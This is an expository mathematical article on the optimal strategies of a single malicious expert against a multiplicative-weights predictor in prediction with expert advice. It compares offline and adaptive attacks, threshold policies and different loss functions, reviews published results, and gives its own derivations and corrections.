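# How much one malicious expert can damage a multiplicative-weights predictor: attacks fixed in advance and adaptive attacks

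## The learner, the malicious expert and the two kinds of attack

Prediction with expert advice is a problem in online learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program predicts one item at a time and finds out after each prediction how far off it was. The program, called the learner, has no information of its own. In every round it combines the predictions of several experts into one, then observes the true outcome. An expert can be any source of predictions, such as a person, a sensor or another program. Multiplicative weights (MW) is a standard rule for combining the experts' predictions. The learner keeps a weight for each expert, predicts with the weighted average, and multiplies the weight of every expert that erred by a fixed number below 1.

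A learner that follows this rule never does much worse than its best expert, whatever the outcomes. This guarantee is why the rule is popular, but it compares the learner only with the best expert. Since 2013, a few papers have covered the case where one expert knows both the truth and the rule, and wants the learner to fail. Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020) give two examples in *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert*. On film sites such as IMDb and Netflix, some users misreport their ratings to steer the result. In sensor fusion, one compromised sensor sends false signals to the station that combines the readings.

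### The multiplicative-weights rule

Suppose there are K experts, each with a starting weight of 1. In every round, each expert predicts 0 or 1, and the learner predicts the fraction of the total weight that belongs to experts that chose 1. The learner's absolute loss is the distance between its prediction and the true outcome, which is 0 or 1. The learner then multiplies the weight of each wrong expert by the penalty factor ε, a constant between 0 and 1, and leaves the other weights unchanged.

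If three experts with equal weights predict 1, 1 and 0, the learner predicts 2/3. When the outcome is 1, the learner's loss is 1/3, and with ε = 0.5 the third expert's weight drops from 1 to 0.5. If the predictions and outcome are the same in the next round, the learner predicts 2/2.5 = 0.8 and loses 0.2. The loss in each round equals the wrong experts' share of the total weight, and most of the calculations below use this fact.

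The closer the penalty factor ε is to 1, the less weight an expert loses for each error and the more slowly the learner adapts. Many papers instead use the learning rate η = ln(1/ε), the amount by which one error lowers the logarithm of an expert's weight.

Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) describe several versions of the rule in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, a report that grew out of papers from 1989. V. G. Vovk published related work on aggregating strategies in 1990. In the simplest version, the learner takes a weighted vote and outputs 0 or 1. Another version, which Etesami and colleagues study, outputs the weighted average. A randomised version outputs 1 with probability equal to the weighted average. When outcomes are 0 or 1, its chance of a mistake in a round equals the absolute loss of the averaging version, so a loss of 0.3 corresponds to a 30% chance of a mistake.

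### The guarantee, and why it does not measure the harm

Let L be the learner's total loss and L* the total loss of the best expert. For the averaging version with equal starting weights, Littlestone and Warmuth prove that

L ≤ (L* ln(1/ε) + ln K) / (1 − ε).

The proof tracks the total weight. In a round with loss ℓ, the wrong experts hold a share ℓ of the total, and their weights are multiplied by ε. This multiplies the total by 1 − (1 − ε)ℓ, which is at most e^(−(1−ε)ℓ). Since the total starts at K, it ends at no more than K e^(−(1−ε)L). It is also at least the best expert's final weight, ε^(L*). Comparing the two bounds and taking logarithms gives the inequality.

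This argument holds wherever the errors come from, so the inequality still applies when one of the experts is malicious. In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997) likewise make no assumption about the sequence of outcomes and compare the learner with its best expert. In *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1995) extend the guarantee to any losses between 0 and 1 and let an adversary choose those losses after seeing the learner's current weights.

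With ε = 1/e, the value that Etesami and colleagues use in their simulations, it reads L ≤ 1.58 L* + 1.58 ln K. A milder penalty of ε = 0.9 brings the factor on L* down to about 1.05, but multiplies ln K by 10. (A learner that makes its weight changes smaller as the rounds go by can push the factor on L* towards 1.)

Suppose that an honest expert errs in 100 of 1,000 rounds, and that the only other expert is malicious. With ε = 1/e, the learner's loss cannot exceed about 159. This upper bound doesn't show whether the malicious expert can cause 59 units of extra loss or only about 5. We also can't attribute the gap between 100 and 159 to the second expert, because the formula still gives 158 with K = 1, when the learner copies its single expert and loses exactly 100. For harsh penalties, the bound may be worthless. At ε = 0.1 the factor on L* is 2.56, so if the honest expert errs in 40% of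 rounds, the bound is higher than the number of rounds.

Researchers usually look for a good learner against the worst possible experts. Etesami and colleagues fix the MW rule and look for the worst that a single expert can do to it, which they describe as a dual to the usual problem.

### One honest expert and one malicious expert

Truong and Kiyavash (2013) first posed this problem in *Optimal adversarial strategies in learning with expert advice*. Most later results use a version with only two experts, though models with more exist. Both experts start with weight 1, and the horizon N is the number of rounds.

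In each round, the honest expert is right with probability μ, its accuracy, independently of everything that happened before. Etesami and colleagues treat a constant μ as an approximation for experts whose accuracy drifts slowly.

Before it answers, the malicious expert knows the true outcome, μ and the learner's rule, but not whether the honest expert will be right in the current round. It tries to maximize the learner's expected total loss. Etesami and colleagues note that knowledge of μ is a modest assumption, because an attacker could estimate it from the honest expert's record. Knowledge of every outcome is a far stronger assumption, which they make to test the rule against the most damaging opponent. The learner only applies its rule and has no way to detect or expel a malicious expert.

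The malicious expert knows the outcome, so in each round it chooses only whether to lie or tell the truth. Whether the outcome is 0 or 1 doesn't affect the loss, so we can leave the outcomes out of the analysis.

Write ρ for the malicious expert's relative weight, meaning its share of the total weight at the start of a round. The honest expert's share is 1 − ρ. Four things can happen:

| Malicious expert | Honest expert | Probability, given the malicious expert's choice | Learner's loss | Malicious expert's new relative weight |
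|---|---|---|---|---|
| lies | right | μ | ρ | ερ / (ερ + 1 − ρ), lower |
| lies | wrong | 1 − μ | 1 | ρ, unchanged |
| tells the truth | right | μ | 0 | ρ, unchanged |
| tells the truth | wrong | 1 − μ | 1 − ρ | ρ / (ρ + ε(1 − ρ)), higher |

The experts' relative weights change only when the experts disagree. If both are right, the learner changes neither weight. If both are wrong, it multiplies both by ε, which leaves their shares the same. So when the malicious expert lies in a round where the honest expert also errs, the learner incurs the maximum loss of 1 and the malicious expert loses no relative weight. Telling the truth raises the malicious expert's share only in rounds where the honest expert is wrong, and these are rare if the honest expert is accurate.

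### The net penalty count

One whole number is enough to keep track of the weights. Let x be the number of rounds in which only the malicious expert erred, minus the number in which only the honest expert did. This is the net penalty count. Rounds in which both erred cancel, so the malicious expert's weight is always ε^x times the honest expert's weight. With equal starting weights its relative weight is

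ρ = s(x) = 1 / (1 + ε^(−x)).

A lie that the honest expert contradicts raises x by 1, and a truth that the honest expert contradicts lowers x by 1. Nothing else changes it. The order of the rounds does not matter for ρ either, only the two counts. The function s falls from 1 towards 0 as x grows, passes through 0.5 at x = 0, and is symmetric in the sense that s(−x) = 1 − s(x). How steeply it falls depends on the penalty factor:

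| x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s(x) with ε = 1/e | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.119 | 0.047 |
| s(x) with ε = 0.9 | 0.552 | 0.526 | 0.500 | 0.474 | 0.448 | 0.422 |

Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020) use the same variable x in *Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction*, but they use the name s(x) for a different function, a step function that equals 1 for negative x and 0 for positive x. This step function replaces the smooth curve once they rescale the problem for long horizons.

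### The expected loss of a round and the honest baseline

Averaging over the honest expert's two possibilities gives the expected loss of a single round. After a lie it is

μρ + (1 − μ) · 1 = 1 − μ + μρ,

and after a truth it is

μ · 0 + (1 − μ)(1 − ρ) = (1 − μ)(1 − ρ).

The honest expert's accuracy cancels when we subtract the second from the first, so a lie raises the learner's loss by exactly ρ compared with a truth in the same round.

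To know how much of the loss is the malicious expert's doing, one needs the loss that the learner would have suffered anyway. Replace the malicious expert with a second honest expert, also of accuracy μ. At the start of a round the weights depend only on past rounds, and each expert errs with probability 1 − μ regardless of the past. The expected loss of the round is then

ρ(1 − μ) + (1 − ρ)(1 − μ) = 1 − μ.

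Over N rounds this adds up to (1 − μ)N. The figure is exact for every N and every ε, even if the two experts tend to err in the same rounds. The learner would lose the same amount by following the one honest expert alone. In their simulations, Etesami and colleagues also use a pair of identical honest experts as the case without an attacker.

The excess loss of an attack is the learner's expected loss above (1 − μ)N. By the two single-round formulas, each lie adds μρ to the excess loss and each truth subtracts (1 − μ)ρ, where ρ is the malicious expert's relative weight in that round. The malicious expert therefore wants to lie when ρ is large and to tell any truths it must when ρ is small.

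Excess loss differs from regret, the usual measure in online learning, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight. The two can even have opposite signs. Suppose the malicious expert tells the truth in all of 1,000 rounds, while the honest expert has accuracy 0.9. Because the malicious expert makes no mistakes, the guarantee limits the learner's total loss to at most ln 2/(1 − ε), about 1.1 for ε = 1/e. The learner's regret is still positive, because the best expert lost nothing, but its excess loss is roughly −99, which means the attacker has greatly reduced its loss. Bayraktar and colleagues therefore study total loss instead of regret.

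### Three rounds, and the attacker's dilemma

Let ε = 1/e, so an error multiplies a weight by 0.368. In the first round both experts have weight 1 and ρ = 0.5. The malicious expert lies, the honest expert is right, and the learner loses 0.5. The malicious expert's weight falls to 0.368, which is 0.269 of the new total weight.

The same thing happens in the second round. The learner loses 0.269, the malicious expert's weight falls to 0.135, and its share of the total weight falls to 0.119. This identical lie does little more than half the damage of the first, and a third would do less than a quarter of the first lie's damage if the honest expert contradicted it again.

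Suppose that in the third round the malicious expert tells the truth instead, and the honest expert errs. The learner loses 0.881 because it now relies mostly on the honest expert. The honest expert's weight drops to 0.368 while the malicious expert's stays at 0.135, so the malicious expert's share rises to 0.269. The net penalty count has gone from 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 1. The honest expert's error caused the loss in this round, and a lie from the malicious expert would have raised it to 1. By telling the truth, the malicious expert gave up 0.119 of damage but regained some influence.

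If the honest expert never made mistakes, the malicious expert could not regain any of that influence by telling the truth. It could then do no better than lie in every round, and the learner's losses of 0.5, 0.269, 0.119, 0.047 and so on would add up to only about 0.96, however long the game lasted. The damage can keep growing with the number of rounds only because the honest expert makes mistakes.

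A lie increases the learner's expected loss in the current round but makes the next lie less effective. Suppose the honest expert has accuracy 0.8. In the first round, the expected loss is 0.6 if the malicious expert lies and 0.1 if it tells the truth, so lying adds 0.5. After a first-round lie, the malicious expert's relative weight is 0.269 with probability 0.8 and 0.5 with probability 0.2, and a second lie then produces an expected loss of 0.452. After a first-round truth, the same second lie would produce an expected loss of 0.637. The first lie therefore reduces the damage in the second round by 0.185, and the lower weight can keep reducing the damage in every later round.

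The attacker faces a dilemma because a lie does harm now but reduces the harm that later lies can do. On average, a lie adds μρ to the excess loss and raises the net penalty count x by μ, while a truth subtracts (1 − μ)ρ from the excess loss and lowers x by 1 − μ. The expected excess loss therefore rises by ρ for each unit that lies add to x and falls by ρ for each unit that truths remove. The attacker would like to lie when ρ is high and tell the truth when ρ is low, but lying lowers ρ and telling the truth raises it. Regaining influence is also slow against a good opponent. At μ = 0.9, the malicious expert needs ten truths on average to lower x by one, and each truth does ρ less immediate damage than a lie would.

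### Offline and online attacks

How well the malicious expert can manage this trade-off depends on what it sees. Etesami and colleagues distinguish two cases. In an offline attack, the malicious expert fixes its whole sequence of predictions before the first round. In an online attack, it chooses each prediction after seeing the outcomes, both experts' predictions and the resulting weights from all earlier rounds. In both cases, it gives its prediction before seeing the honest expert's prediction for that round.

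An offline attack amounts to a list of N entries, each a lie or a truth, so there are 2^N possible offline attacks. An online attack is a rule that assigns a lie or a truth to every possible history. With three rounds, there are 8 offline attacks. An online attacker makes one choice for the first round, two for the second (one for each possible result of the first), and four for the third (one for each possible pair of earlier results). These seven choices give 2^7 = 128 possible online attacks.

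The offline attacker does not know its current relative weight. Suppose an attack opens with three lies against an honest expert of accuracy 0.8, again with ε = 1/e. There is a 51% chance that the honest expert contradicted all three, which reduces the malicious expert's relative weight to 0.047, so a fourth lie would do almost no damage. There is a 38% chance that the honest expert contradicted two, which leaves the malicious expert with a weight of 0.119. In the remaining 10% or so of cases, that weight is 0.269 or the original 0.5, and another lie would still do real damage. The offline attacker must give the same fourth answer in all these cases, whereas the online attacker can choose its answer based on which case has occurred.

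An online attacker can carry out any offline attack by ignoring what it sees. The best online attack is therefore at least as damaging as the best offline attack for every horizon, accuracy and penalty factor.

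## 2013 to 2018: the first optimal attacks, and why the loss function matters

In 2013, Truong and Kiyavash looked for an online attacker's best policy, meaning its rule for when to lie and when to tell the truth. The best policy depends on the loss function, the formula that converts the learner's error into a loss. Under logarithmic loss the attacker should lie in every round, but under absolute loss it sometimes does better by telling the truth.

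The fullest account of this work is Truong's (2018) doctoral dissertation, *Learning from Expert Advice Framework*, which extends the logarithmic result from two experts to any number and adds a theorem about absolute loss.

### The attack as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process models repeated decisions with random outcomes. At each step, a decision maker observes the current state, picks an action, and collects a reward. The process then moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action.

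The malicious expert is the decision maker here. With two experts, the state is its relative weight ρ, or equivalently the net penalty count x. Its two actions are to lie or tell the truth. The reward is the learner's expected loss in the round, and the transition is the change in x.

Dynamic programming solves such a problem from the end. Let V_n(x) be the largest expected absolute loss that the attacker can cause in n remaining rounds, with V_0(x) = 0. Then V_n(x) is the larger of

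lie: 1 − μ + μs(x) + μV_(n−1)(x + 1) + (1 − μ)V_(n−1)(x)

truth: (1 − μ)(1 − s(x)) + μV_(n−1)(x) + (1 − μ)V_(n−1)(x − 1).

In the last round, the malicious expert has no later rounds to consider, so lying is always better. The solution for one remaining round gives the solution for two, and so on back to the first round.

Truong contrasts this model with the games researchers usually study in online learning, where one opponent sets the losses of all the experts. Here the honest experts answer at random and the learner follows a known rule. Standard methods for decision processes therefore apply, because only the malicious expert makes strategic choices. Truong also proves that raising the malicious expert's weight, with the honest experts' weights unchanged, never reduces the damage it can still do.

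### Logarithmic loss: lie in every round

Logarithmic loss treats the learner's prediction as a probability and equals −ln q, where q is the probability the learner gave to the true outcome. The loss is 0.105 when q is 0.9, 0.693 when q is 0.5, and 4.605 when q is 0.01. It is infinite when q is 0, which would happen whenever both experts were wrong.

To keep the loss finite, Truong lets the experts predict δ or 1 − δ instead of 0 or 1, where δ is a small positive number. (The dissertation calls this number ε, but it is unrelated to the penalty factor.) If both experts are wrong, the learner gives the true outcome probability δ and loses ln(1/δ). The learner also updates the weights differently, multiplying each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to the true outcome. This multiplies a wrong expert's weight by δ and a right expert's by 1 − δ.

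Truong proves that lying in every round is then optimal, for any number of honest experts and any accuracies. The proof works backwards from the last round, where a lie is best. Suppose that lying is best in all rounds after the current one, and compare two plans for this round and the next: truth then lie, and lie then truth. Both plans leave the same weights, because the learner multiplies the malicious expert's weight once by δ and once by 1 − δ. Under logarithmic loss, they also cause the same expected loss over the two rounds. But an attacker who lies now can do better by lying again in the next round, by assumption, so lying now beats telling the truth now.

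A shorter argument gives the same result. Let W be the total weight before a round and W′ the total after it. The probability that the learner gives to the true outcome is exactly W′/W, so its loss is ln W − ln W′. When we add up all the rounds, everything cancels except the first and last totals, and the learner's total loss is

ln(W at the start) − ln(W at the end).

Each lie reduces the malicious expert's final weight and changes nothing else in this formula. The order of lies and truths doesn't matter, and neither do the honest experts' answers. Even an attacker who knew those answers in advance would do best to lie every time.

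The same formula shows that this optimal attack does little damage. When two experts both start at weight 1, the final total weight is at least the honest expert's final weight, so the learner's loss exceeds the honest expert's by at most ln 2, or 0.693, however long the game lasts. With δ = 0.01, the first lie that the honest expert contradicts causes 0.683 of that 0.693.

A misprint in Truong's example for two experts makes the attack look far more damaging than it is. The example gives the learner's loss from the next lie, after j contradicted lies, as ln(1 + e^j), which grows with j even though the malicious expert is losing weight. The exponent should be −j. The corrected terms, ln(1 + e^(−j)), shrink quickly and add up to at most about 1.21. This limit differs from ln 2 because the example uses a fixed penalty of 1/e.

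### The condition on the loss function, and square loss

Truong and Kiyavash also give a sufficient condition on the loss function for always lying to be optimal. In the dissertation's proof, the loss function matters mainly in the step that swaps a lie and a truth. The backward argument works if, whatever the current weights, a truth followed by a lie never causes the learner more loss than a lie followed by a truth. The only other property it needs is that a lie raises the loss in its own round, which is true of every sensible loss function.

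Their experiments showed that the condition is not necessary. Square loss, the square of the absolute loss, fails the condition, but always lying was again the optimal policy.

A calculation with the penalty 1/e shows how the swap can fail. If the malicious expert holds 0.731 of the weight and the honest expert has accuracy 0.5, telling the truth and then lying adds 0.016 more to the learner's loss than lying and then telling the truth. The swap fails only when the malicious expert holds more than half of the weight. Even then, lying twice causes more loss than either order, so the attacker gains nothing by telling the truth.

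### Absolute loss: the threshold policy

For absolute loss, the 2013 experiments suggested a threshold policy, in which the attacker tells the truth while its relative weight is below some value and lies when it is above. In the dissertation, Truong computed the optimal policy for an 18-round game with an honest expert of accuracy 0.7. In every round a single threshold separated truths from lies, and this threshold fell as the game went on. With fewer rounds left, the attacker has less time to use any weight it regains.

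Truong notes that the optimal policy for a game of fixed length can be very irregular, which makes it hard to analyse. Truong, Etesami and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Attack Strategies Against Predictors*, therefore studied two experts with discounted loss. (They also approximated the case of many honest experts with a mean-field model.)

Discounting makes later losses count for less. The attacker multiplies the weight on the loss by β, a number between 0 and 1, after each round, so with β = 0.9 the first three rounds count 1, 0.9 and 0.81. We can also read β as the chance that the game continues after each round, which makes the expected number of rounds 1/(1 − β), or 10 for β = 0.9. If the game has no fixed end, the future looks the same from every round, so the threshold no longer changes over time.

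The theorem covers a penalty factor of 1/e and discount factors below 1/e, about 0.368. It establishes that a threshold policy is optimal, both for games of fixed length and for games without end. For endless games, the threshold τ is

τ = ½ [1 + θ − √((1 + θ)² − 4((1 + e²)θ − e)/(e − 1)²)],

where θ = βμ(1 − μ) / (1 − β(μ² + (1 − μ)²)).

For a different penalty factor ε, 1/ε replaces e in the formula for τ, and the theorem applies when β < ε.

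In this range, the attacker never tells the truth. The threshold τ is positive only if θ exceeds e/(1 + e²), about 0.324. For a given β, θ is largest at μ = 0.5, where it equals β/(4 − 2β). If β is below 1/e, θ is below 0.113 and τ is negative. The attacker's relative weight can't be negative, so it is always above the threshold and the attacker lies in every round. This is unsurprising, since a game with β below 1/e lasts less than 1.6 rounds on average.

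The formula is still useful, because it also holds for larger β, where truths do occur. To see why, compare lie then truth with truth then lie once more, starting from relative weight ρ. Let ρ⁺ be the malicious expert's relative weight after x falls by 1, and ρ⁻ its relative weight after x rises by 1. Both orders lead to the same weights with the same probabilities. With the second round discounted by β, lying first causes more loss than lying second by

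ρ(1 − β(μ² + (1 − μ)²)) − βμ(1 − μ)(ρ⁺ + ρ⁻).

This difference is zero at ρ = τ, positive above τ and negative below it. An attacker that plans a truth and a lie should therefore lie first above the threshold and tell the truth first below it. Applying this comparison to one weight level after another, starting from the threshold, proves that the policy is optimal for every β below 1. Truong's proof uses the special case of β below 1/e, where the difference is positive for all weights. Together with the backward argument for logarithmic loss, this is enough to show that always lying is optimal in that range.

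The following thresholds come from the formula with ε = 1/e:

| Honest expert's accuracy μ | β = 0.8 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.95 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | always lie | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | always lie | always lie | 0.14 | 0.39 |

A more accurate honest expert lowers the threshold, because telling the truth restores the malicious expert's weight only when the honest expert errs. A more patient attacker, with a higher β, has a higher threshold, and all the thresholds approach 0.5 as β approaches 1. In 2020, Etesami and colleagues and Bayraktar and colleagues analysed adaptive attacks without discounting.

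### A worked case

With μ = 0.5 and β = 0.9, θ = 0.225/0.55 = 0.409, and the formula gives τ = 0.20. Both experts start with equal weights, so the malicious expert's relative weight is 0.5 and it lies. After one contradicted lie, its relative weight is 0.269, still above the threshold, so it lies again. A second contradicted lie reduces the weight to 0.119, below the threshold, so the malicious expert tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake. That mistake brings the malicious expert's relative weight back to 0.269, and it resumes lying.

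From then on, the malicious expert's weight moves back and forth between 0.269 and 0.119. Under a threshold policy, the attacker may return to telling the truth after lying, since each contradicted lie can push the weight below the threshold again. Truong describes the policy as telling the truth up to some stage and lying after that, which isn't true in general. With equal starting weights, the attacker starts with a lie because the threshold is always below 0.5.

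With the honest expert alone, the learner's discounted total loss would be 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Always lying adds 0.761 to this, and the threshold policy adds 0.840. Lying only from 0.5 would add 0.770, and continuing to lie at 0.119 would add 0.803, both less than the threshold policy. Telling the truth at the right moments therefore increases the excess loss by about 10% compared with always lying, but increases the learner's total loss by less than 1.5%.

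### Why the loss functions lead to different attacks

Suppose that many rounds remain, losses are not discounted, and the attacker will lie in every round after this one. It is considering whether to tell the truth now. Let Q(z) be the loss when the learner's prediction is at distance z from the outcome, so Q(z) = z for absolute loss and Q(z) = z² for square loss.

If the honest expert is right in this round, telling the truth only delays the malicious expert's lies by one round. The lies then cause the same sequence of shrinking losses, but the attacker misses the last and smallest one. In a long game, that missed loss hardly matters.

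If the honest expert is wrong, a lie costs the learner Q(1), the maximum. A truth costs it only Q(1 − ρ) now, but raises the malicious expert's relative weight to ρ⁺. The later sequence of losses then starts with an extra term, Q(ρ⁺). So the truth pays if

Q(1 − ρ) + Q(ρ⁺) > Q(1).

With equal weights and a penalty of 1/e, ρ is 0.5 and ρ⁺ is 0.731. Under absolute loss, the truth yields 0.5 + 0.731 = 1.231, and the lie yields 1. The truth's total under this loss is always above 1 because it equals 1 + ρ⁺ − ρ, and telling the truth raises the weight, so ρ⁺ is larger than ρ. Discounting shrinks the ρ⁺ term because it comes later, so an impatient attacker only lies.

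Under square loss the truth yields 0.25 + 0.534 = 0.784, which is less than 1. Squaring shrinks middling errors relative to the maximum error, so the attacker gains more by making the learner completely wrong once than partly wrong twice. With a penalty of 1/e the sum stays below 1 for every ρ, so a single truth never helps the attacker, which confirms what Truong and Kiyavash saw in their experiments. But this result depends on the penalty. At ε = 0.1 and equal weights, the sum is 0.25 + 0.826 = 1.076, and in a long game the attacker gains by starting with a truth.

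Logarithmic loss, with its own weight update, is the borderline case. For δ = 0.01 and equal weights, if the malicious expert tells the truth, the learner loses 0.693 now and 3.922 later, or 4.615 in all. If the expert lies, the learner loses the same total: 4.605, plus the 0.010 that it loses in any round in which it follows a correct expert. Lying is the better attack only because telling the truth leaves the malicious expert with slightly more weight at the end of the game.

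The published explanations are less exact. Truong attributes the difficulty of absolute loss to its growing much faster than logarithmic loss, but it grows more slowly. For an error z, the absolute loss z has a slope of 1, while the logarithmic loss −ln(1 − z) has a slope of at least 1. Etesami and colleagues come closer when they call the logarithmic result "not very surprising" because the gain from a false report outweighs the lost credibility, although over a long game it barely does.

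## January 2020: when the attack is fixed in advance, always lying is nearly optimal

Work up to 2018 left open how much an attacker in a long game with absolute loss can gain by sometimes telling the truth. In January 2020, Etesami and colleagues settled this for offline attacks, which are fixed in advance. They proved that always lying, which they call the false policy, causes almost as much loss as the best offline attack.

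Their theorem compares one attack with another, so we also need the loss from always lying to know how much harm either does.

### The loss from always lying

Suppose the malicious expert lies in all N rounds and the honest expert is right in Z of them. In the other N − Z rounds both experts are wrong, so the learner loses 1 and the relative weights stay the same. In each of the Z rounds where the honest expert is right, the learner loses the malicious expert's current relative weight. That weight is s(0) the first time, s(1) the second time, and so on. The learner's total loss is therefore

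N − Z + s(0) + s(1) + … + s(Z − 1),

whatever the order in which the honest expert's errors fall.

The number Z has a binomial distribution with N trials and success probability μ, so its mean is μN. The term s(j) appears in the sum only if Z is larger than j. Taking the average gives the formula that Etesami and colleagues prove:

expected loss = (1 − μ)N + Σ P(Z > j) s(j), summed over j = 0, 1, 2, …

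The first part is the honest baseline and the sum is the excess loss. No probability exceeds 1, so the excess loss is at most s(0) + s(1) + s(2) + …, which is about 0.96 for ε = 1/e, the same as the total against an honest expert that never errs.

With μ = 0.5 and N = 1,000, the honest expert is almost certain to be right often enough for all the terms that matter. The learner's expected loss is then about 501, compared with a baseline of 500. The attack would still add less than 1 over a million rounds. For an honest expert that errs in 100 of 1,000 rounds, the learner's guarantee allowed up to 59 units of extra loss, but always lying adds less than one.

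The limit depends on how harshly the learner penalises errors:

| Penalty factor ε | 0.1 | 1/e | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest excess loss from always lying | 0.60 | 0.96 | 6.8 | 69 |

When ε is close to 1, the limit is close to ln 2/η + 1/4, where η is the learning rate. The limit is higher when η is small because the learner takes longer to reduce the malicious expert's weight. The starting weights matter less. If the malicious expert starts with 90% of the total weight and ε is 1/e, the limit rises from 0.96 to only 2.76.

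### Theorem 1 and its proof

For absolute loss, equal starting weights and any penalty factor, Theorem 1 of Etesami and colleagues states that

(loss from the best offline attack) / (loss from always lying) = 1 + O(√(log N / N)),

with the logarithm taken to base 1/ε. The O means that the gap is at most a constant times √(log N / N), where the constant doesn't depend on N. For N = 10,000 and ε = 1/e the square root is 0.03. Because always lying costs the learner at least (1 − μ)N, the theorem amounts to saying that the best offline attack adds at most a multiple of √(N log N) to the loss.

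A regret bound also has an error term that shrinks relative to N, but it compares the learner with a fixed expert or action. Here the comparison covers all 2^N sequences of lies and truths. The paper describes it as surprising that this extra freedom helps the attacker so little.

The proof first cuts an attack into blocks of consecutive lies or consecutive truths, so the sequence lie, lie, truth, lie, lie becomes blocks of two lies, one truth and two lies. Suppose the attacker has told n lies and m truths so far. Let X be the number of those lies that the honest expert contradicted, and Y the number of those truths on which the honest expert erred. X and Y are independent binomial variables, and the net penalty count is X − Y. The distribution of the malicious expert's relative weight therefore depends only on the number of lies and truths, not on their order.

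The loss depends on the order of lies and truths. With μ = 0.8 and ε = 1/e, telling the truth in the first round raises the malicious expert's relative weight by 0.046 on average, so later lies can do more damage. After ten lies, telling the truth raises it by only about 0.0003, because the honest expert has nearly all the weight by then.

The losses in a block of lies form a sum of consecutive values s(x) + s(x + 1) + …. For ε = 1/e, each term s(r) is close to ln(1 + e^(−r)) − ln(1 + e^(−r−1)), so the whole sum is close to the difference between two logarithms, one for each end of the block. A similar approximation works for a block of truths. When we add the blocks together, the logarithms cancel except at the start and end of the game, and those that remain contribute at most ln 2 to the excess loss.

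The approximation errors don't cancel. Apart from a constant of at most 1/2, which the paper omits and which doesn't affect the result, they add up to at most 2B, where B is what the authors call the bonus term:

B = Σ E[relative weight after the block − relative weight before it], summed over the blocks of truths.

The proof bounds B by approximating X − Y with a normal distribution. After t rounds its standard deviation is √(tμ(1 − μ)), so the chance that the two experts have similar weights falls in proportion to 1/√t. Adding up the blocks gives B = O(√(N ln N)), and dividing by (1 − μ)N gives the theorem.

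The logarithm in this bound is unnecessary. It comes from a single lemma about the sum of m/√M over the blocks of truths, where m is the length of a block and M is the number of truths told by the end of it. The lemma's proof bounds this sum with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. But each m/√M is at most 2(√M − √(M − m)), and these differences telescope, so the sum is at most twice the square root of the total number of truths. With this change, the same proof gives 1 + O(1/√N).

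### An exact formula for the excess loss

A shorter argument, which does not appear in the published papers, gives the excess loss exactly. Define

F(x) = s(x) + s(x + 1) + s(x + 2) + …

F(x) is the excess loss the malicious expert would still cause if it lied forever, starting from net penalty count x. So F(x) − F(x + 1) = s(x).

If the malicious expert lies in a round that starts at count x, the expected excess loss of the round is μs(x). With probability μ the count rises to x + 1, which lowers F, the damage still available, by s(x). F therefore falls by μs(x) on average, which equals the expected damage done in the round.

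If the malicious expert tells the truth, the expected excess loss of the round is −(1 − μ)s(x). With probability 1 − μ the count falls to x − 1, which raises F by s(x − 1). Telling the truth therefore adds (1 − μ)s(x − 1) to the expected damage available later and gives up (1 − μ)s(x) now. The net gain is (1 − μ)[s(x − 1) − s(x)], which is positive because s is decreasing.

Summing over all N rounds gives, for any attack,

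excess loss = F(0) − E F(x_N) + (1 − μ) E Σ [s(x − 1) − s(x)],

where x_N is the count at the end of the game and the last sum runs over the truthful rounds only.

The simplest test is a one-round game in which the malicious expert tells the truth. The first two terms give −(1 − μ)s(−1) and the last gives (1 − μ)[s(−1) − 1/2]. All three sum to −(1 − μ)/2, which matches the single-round formula at ρ = 0.5.

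In a truthful round, the malicious expert's relative weight rises from s(x) to s(x − 1) with probability 1 − μ and otherwise stays the same. The last term is therefore the expected total relative weight that the attacker regains by telling the truth, which is the bonus term B. The published proof has 2B in its upper bound, but the coefficient should be 1.

An attacker therefore starts with F(0) of damage available, and each truth adds to that amount. Whatever remains at the end, E F(x_N), is wasted, so a good attack finishes with a run of lies. If the attacker always lies, B is zero and the formula reduces to F(0) − E F(Z), the same sum as before.

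The gain from a truth depends heavily on the current weights. For ε = 1/e, the difference s(x − 1) − s(x) takes these values:

| x | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s(x − 1) − s(x) | 0.029 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.029 |

The differences add up to 1 over all whole numbers x, and the six values of x from −2 to 3 account for 91% of that. A truth is worth telling only in this range, where the two experts have similar weights. Outside it, the malicious expert either already has so much weight that a truth can add little, or has so little that one error by the honest expert hardly helps it.

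### Why an offline attacker cannot keep the weights equal

The net penalty count has a simple form. Let H be the number of rounds so far in which the honest expert was right, and T the number of truths that the malicious expert has told. Then

x = H − T.

Rounds in which both experts are right add 1 to each of H and T, so they cancel.

The offline attacker chooses T for every round in advance but has no influence on H. After t rounds, H has mean μt and standard deviation √(tμ(1 − μ)). By telling truths at the right rate, the attacker can keep the average of x near zero, but it cannot reduce the standard deviation of x. At μ = 0.5, this is 5 after 100 rounds and 50 after 10,000 rounds, whichever fixed attack it uses. The useful range stays only about six units wide, so the attacker tells a growing share of its truths when x is outside that range and they achieve nothing. An online attacker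 can do much more harm because it can observe x and return it to the useful range.

*A sharp uniform bound for the distribution of sums of Bernoulli trials* (2008) proves that the number of successes in independent trials takes any single value with probability at most 0.4688/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of that number. (A somewhat smaller constant is enough when the trials have equal success probabilities, as here.) Since the differences s(x − 1) − s(x) add up to 1, the expected difference in a truthful round that follows t earlier rounds is at most 0.4688/√(tμ(1 − μ)).

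The first round needs separate treatment, because x is then exactly 0. Even if we count a gain of this size for every later round, the sum of 1/√t over the game is at most 2√N. Every offline attack therefore satisfies

excess loss ≤ F(0) + (1 − μ)[s(−1) − 1/2] + 0.94 √(N(1 − μ)/μ).

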